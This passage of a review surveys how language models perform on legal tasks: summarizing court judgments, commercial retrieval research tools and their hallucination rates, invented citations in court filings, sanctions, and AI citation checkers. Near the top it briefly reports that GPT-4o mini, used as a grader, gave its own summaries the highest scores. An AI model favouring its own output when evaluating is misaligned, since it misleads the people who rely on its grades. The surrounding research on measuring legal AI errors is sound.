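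Wright and colleagues write that learning to cite evidence "uniformly and significantly improved" the summaries. On LexAbSumm, however, all three Llama models got worse with either kind of training, while Mistral Nemo and Mixtral improved. GPT-4o mini graded the summaries and gave its own the highest scores.

### What experts find in summaries of judgments

The US Supreme Court publishes a summary, called a syllabus, with its opinions. A lawyer employed by the court writes it and the justices approve it. For *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) collected 25,600 opinions with their syllabuses and compared models' summaries with the syllabuses.

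The small model Mistral 7B beat larger models on most automatic scores, but legal experts found hallucinations in its summaries, including wrong citations of precedent and misstated facts. They consistently ranked GPT-4's summaries as clearer and better at including the important information. When language models graded the summaries, their grades matched the experts' judgments no better than the older automatic scores did.

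Automatic scores can miss serious legal errors because a summary that says "reversed" instead of "affirmed" may share nearly all its words with a correct one. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) applies a more useful standard to summaries of Indian court judgments. Law experts rate the summaries for factual consistency and coverage of important information, and separately check whether they give the court's reasons for its decision.

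Another problem with using famous old opinions is that a model's training data may include discussions of them. *Gavel* (2026) therefore uses documents from American civil rights cases filed in 2025.

A summary can get the outcome wrong while using the right legal vocabulary. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models on tasks from Korean courts. In one case, the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. One model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary that reversed the outcome by saying the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. The summary also turned a judgment about one person into a general rule that capacity depends on something like a fixed IQ threshold.

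None of these tests measured whether summaries favour one party. The San Diego tone labels would not suit this well, since the same ruling is good for one side and bad for the other. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), GPT-4's summaries of Supreme Court opinions sometimes introduced counterarguments or commentary, so the researchers told the model to write persuasively, like a justice. That instruction should keep the majority's position intact, but it could make a contested ruling sound more settled than it was.

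### Commercial research tools that use retrieval

Legal research tools retrieve cases and statutes before a model writes an answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025.

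They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the main tests:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

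An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete. A second labeller independently labelled 48 answers and agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
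| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, had about the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers rather than the full body of case law.

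Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were equally common per word, length alone would raise a 17% rate to about 26%, which would explain roughly half the gap between the two products.

Some of the errors reversed what a court had held. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had counted collateral as a return of part of a fraudulently obtained loan, but the court had held the opposite. In another answer, it wrote that an appeals court had recognised a section of the federal criminal code as unconstitutional. The appeals court had rejected that argument. It had only discussed an earlier Supreme Court decision that struck down one application of one subsection, and the answer omitted that limit.

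### The vendors' narrower definition

When LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, it said "our promise is not perfection", but promised that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws. By this definition, a link to a real case is not a hallucination, even if the case doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

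Magesh and colleagues object that if only invented citations counted as hallucinations, a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still be called hallucination-free. Their definition also covers real citations that don't support the claim. This suits legal work better, because a lawyer cites a case to support a particular claim. A real but irrelevant citation may also be harder to spot than an invented one.

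The vendors have a stronger case that the results are out of date, since LexisNexis released its second version after the tests. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results appeared, so it was partly responsible for the initial focus on its more limited product.

The study's finding that retrieval reduces hallucinations also calls for some caution, because the comparison was with GPT-4 without retrieval, instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". If GPT-4 had been allowed to hedge more freely, it might have made fewer false statements, which would narrow the gap.

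### Law that has changed

Some answers gave outdated legal rules, even though retrieval should protect against a model's outdated knowledge of the law. In response to a test question, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Another answer relied on a California rule about vehicle searches and cited the decision that had overturned it.

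Retrieval systems usually look for similar text, and an overruled case discusses the same subject in much the same words as the case that replaced it. A search can therefore return both, and the model must work out which court's decision prevails.

Comparing a summary with its source won't reveal this problem, just as it won't reveal that a medical guideline is outdated. A lawyer must also check whether the judgment is still good law, which commercial databases show with warning flags.

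Those flags may leave the claims that most need checking without a source. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool make several claims based on overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software removed flagged citations after the model had written the answer.

### Later tests of research tools

In October 2025 the company Vals AI published results for three smaller legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* used 200 questions and defined an accurate answer as one with no incorrect elements. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports these scores:

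| Product or group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

With 200 questions, differences of one or two points between products could easily be due to chance. The legal products scored higher on source quality, averaging 76% against 70% for ChatGPT. Scores were 11 points lower on average for questions that covered several states.

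The lawyers' score provides the human baseline that Magesh and colleagues lacked. An error rate of about 20% is less alarming if lawyers do no better, although they outperformed the AI products on roughly a third of question types, especially those requiring close interpretation.

The results don't update the 2024 rates for the market leaders. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools.

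### Invented cases in court filings

A model without retrieval can invent a case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number.

The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so its rate may not apply to current models.

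LLMs seem particularly weak on case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of references to precedents contained a hallucination, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes.

The most widely used count of such errors in court comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives 712 decisions as of late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The database had 1,398 entries in early May 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, gives 2,184 for 10 October.

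The list therefore grew by about five decisions a day both before and after May, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. These figures count court decisions, not filings, and omit errors that nobody noticed or that a judge chose not to mention, so they don't measure how common invented citations are. Some of the growth may also come from courts checking more carefully.

Lawyers are involved in only about two-fifths of the American decisions. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 such decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Many of the decisions that don't involve lawyers concern people representing themselves, who often can't afford a commercial legal database.

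Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Court rules and sanctions

American lawyers already had a professional duty to check their citations, but courts have added specific rules. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules, apparently Florida's, requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". South Korea's 2025 guidelines for judges reserve legal interpretation and decisions for humans.

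Penalties range from a warning to the loss of a career. In one Alabama case, a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's legal fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. These measures may still have prevented some errors. Lawyers' use of AI has grown over the same period, and nobody knows how many errors there would have been without the measures.

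### How well AI can check citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested AI systems as citation checkers. They inserted errors into excerpts from old appeal briefs and added statements about cases that models had written. The checkers in the last two rows could search legal databases and the web:

| Checker | Errors found | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
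| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With search, GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Part of the difficulty was that about a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or page numbers. CourtListener, the free database they used, also lacks some real cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the correct citations missing from CourtListener, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.

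False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contained errors. If only 6.57% did, which was the rate of invented cases for GPT-5.1, the share of warnings that were correct would fall to about 41% for Claude Code and 13% for GPT-5, assuming each checker flagged good and bad citations at the same rates as before.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed the search problem by giving models the text of the cited page or case. Almost every model flagged at least 93% of citations to a random wrong case. They did much worse when the case was right but the page was wrong. The table gives results for court opinions, with d′, the measure used earlier for news items, to show how well each model separated wrong pages from valid citations:

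| Model | Wrong pages flagged | Valid citations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 11.2% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 1.4 |

GPT-4o found the most wrong pages, but only by objecting to a third of the good citations as well. Verma concludes that more capable models don't reliably do better, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 found the fewest wrong pages. But Opus was as good as the other two recent models at telling wrong pages from good citations, as measured by d′. It found fewer because its threshold for objecting was higher.

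Models often accepted a citation to the wrong page because the page was on the right topic. Telling them to check that the cited page supported the claim raised detection of wrong pages by 10 to 28 points on court opinions, but also increased false alarms. Some apparent misses may be reasonable, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

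### What each remedy reduces

| Remedy | What tests show it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | False or unsupported answers, compared with GPT-4 without retrieval | Hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers in 2024 |
| Automatic citation checking | Invented cases and mismatched names, if someone acts on the warnings | Many wrong page numbers, and false alarms |
| Training on shuffled text | Uneven use of long documents, in some models | Less exact quotation than with training in the natural order |
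| Human review | No measured reduction | Unknown |

Courts rely most on human review, but none of these studies measured how many AI errors lawyers catch. In CaseSumm, expert readers found hallucinations that automatic scores missed, but they were assessing summaries for research rather than preparing a filing on deadline. Human checking also misses mistakes. GPT-5 found more than ten citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before AI drafting became common.

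Software could make review more effective by pointing reviewers to likely errors. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes a tool that shows reviewers which facts a summary of witness testimony omits and which of its claims lack support. Such a tool might also save time, and some lawyers have told courts that they didn't check citations because they lacked time.
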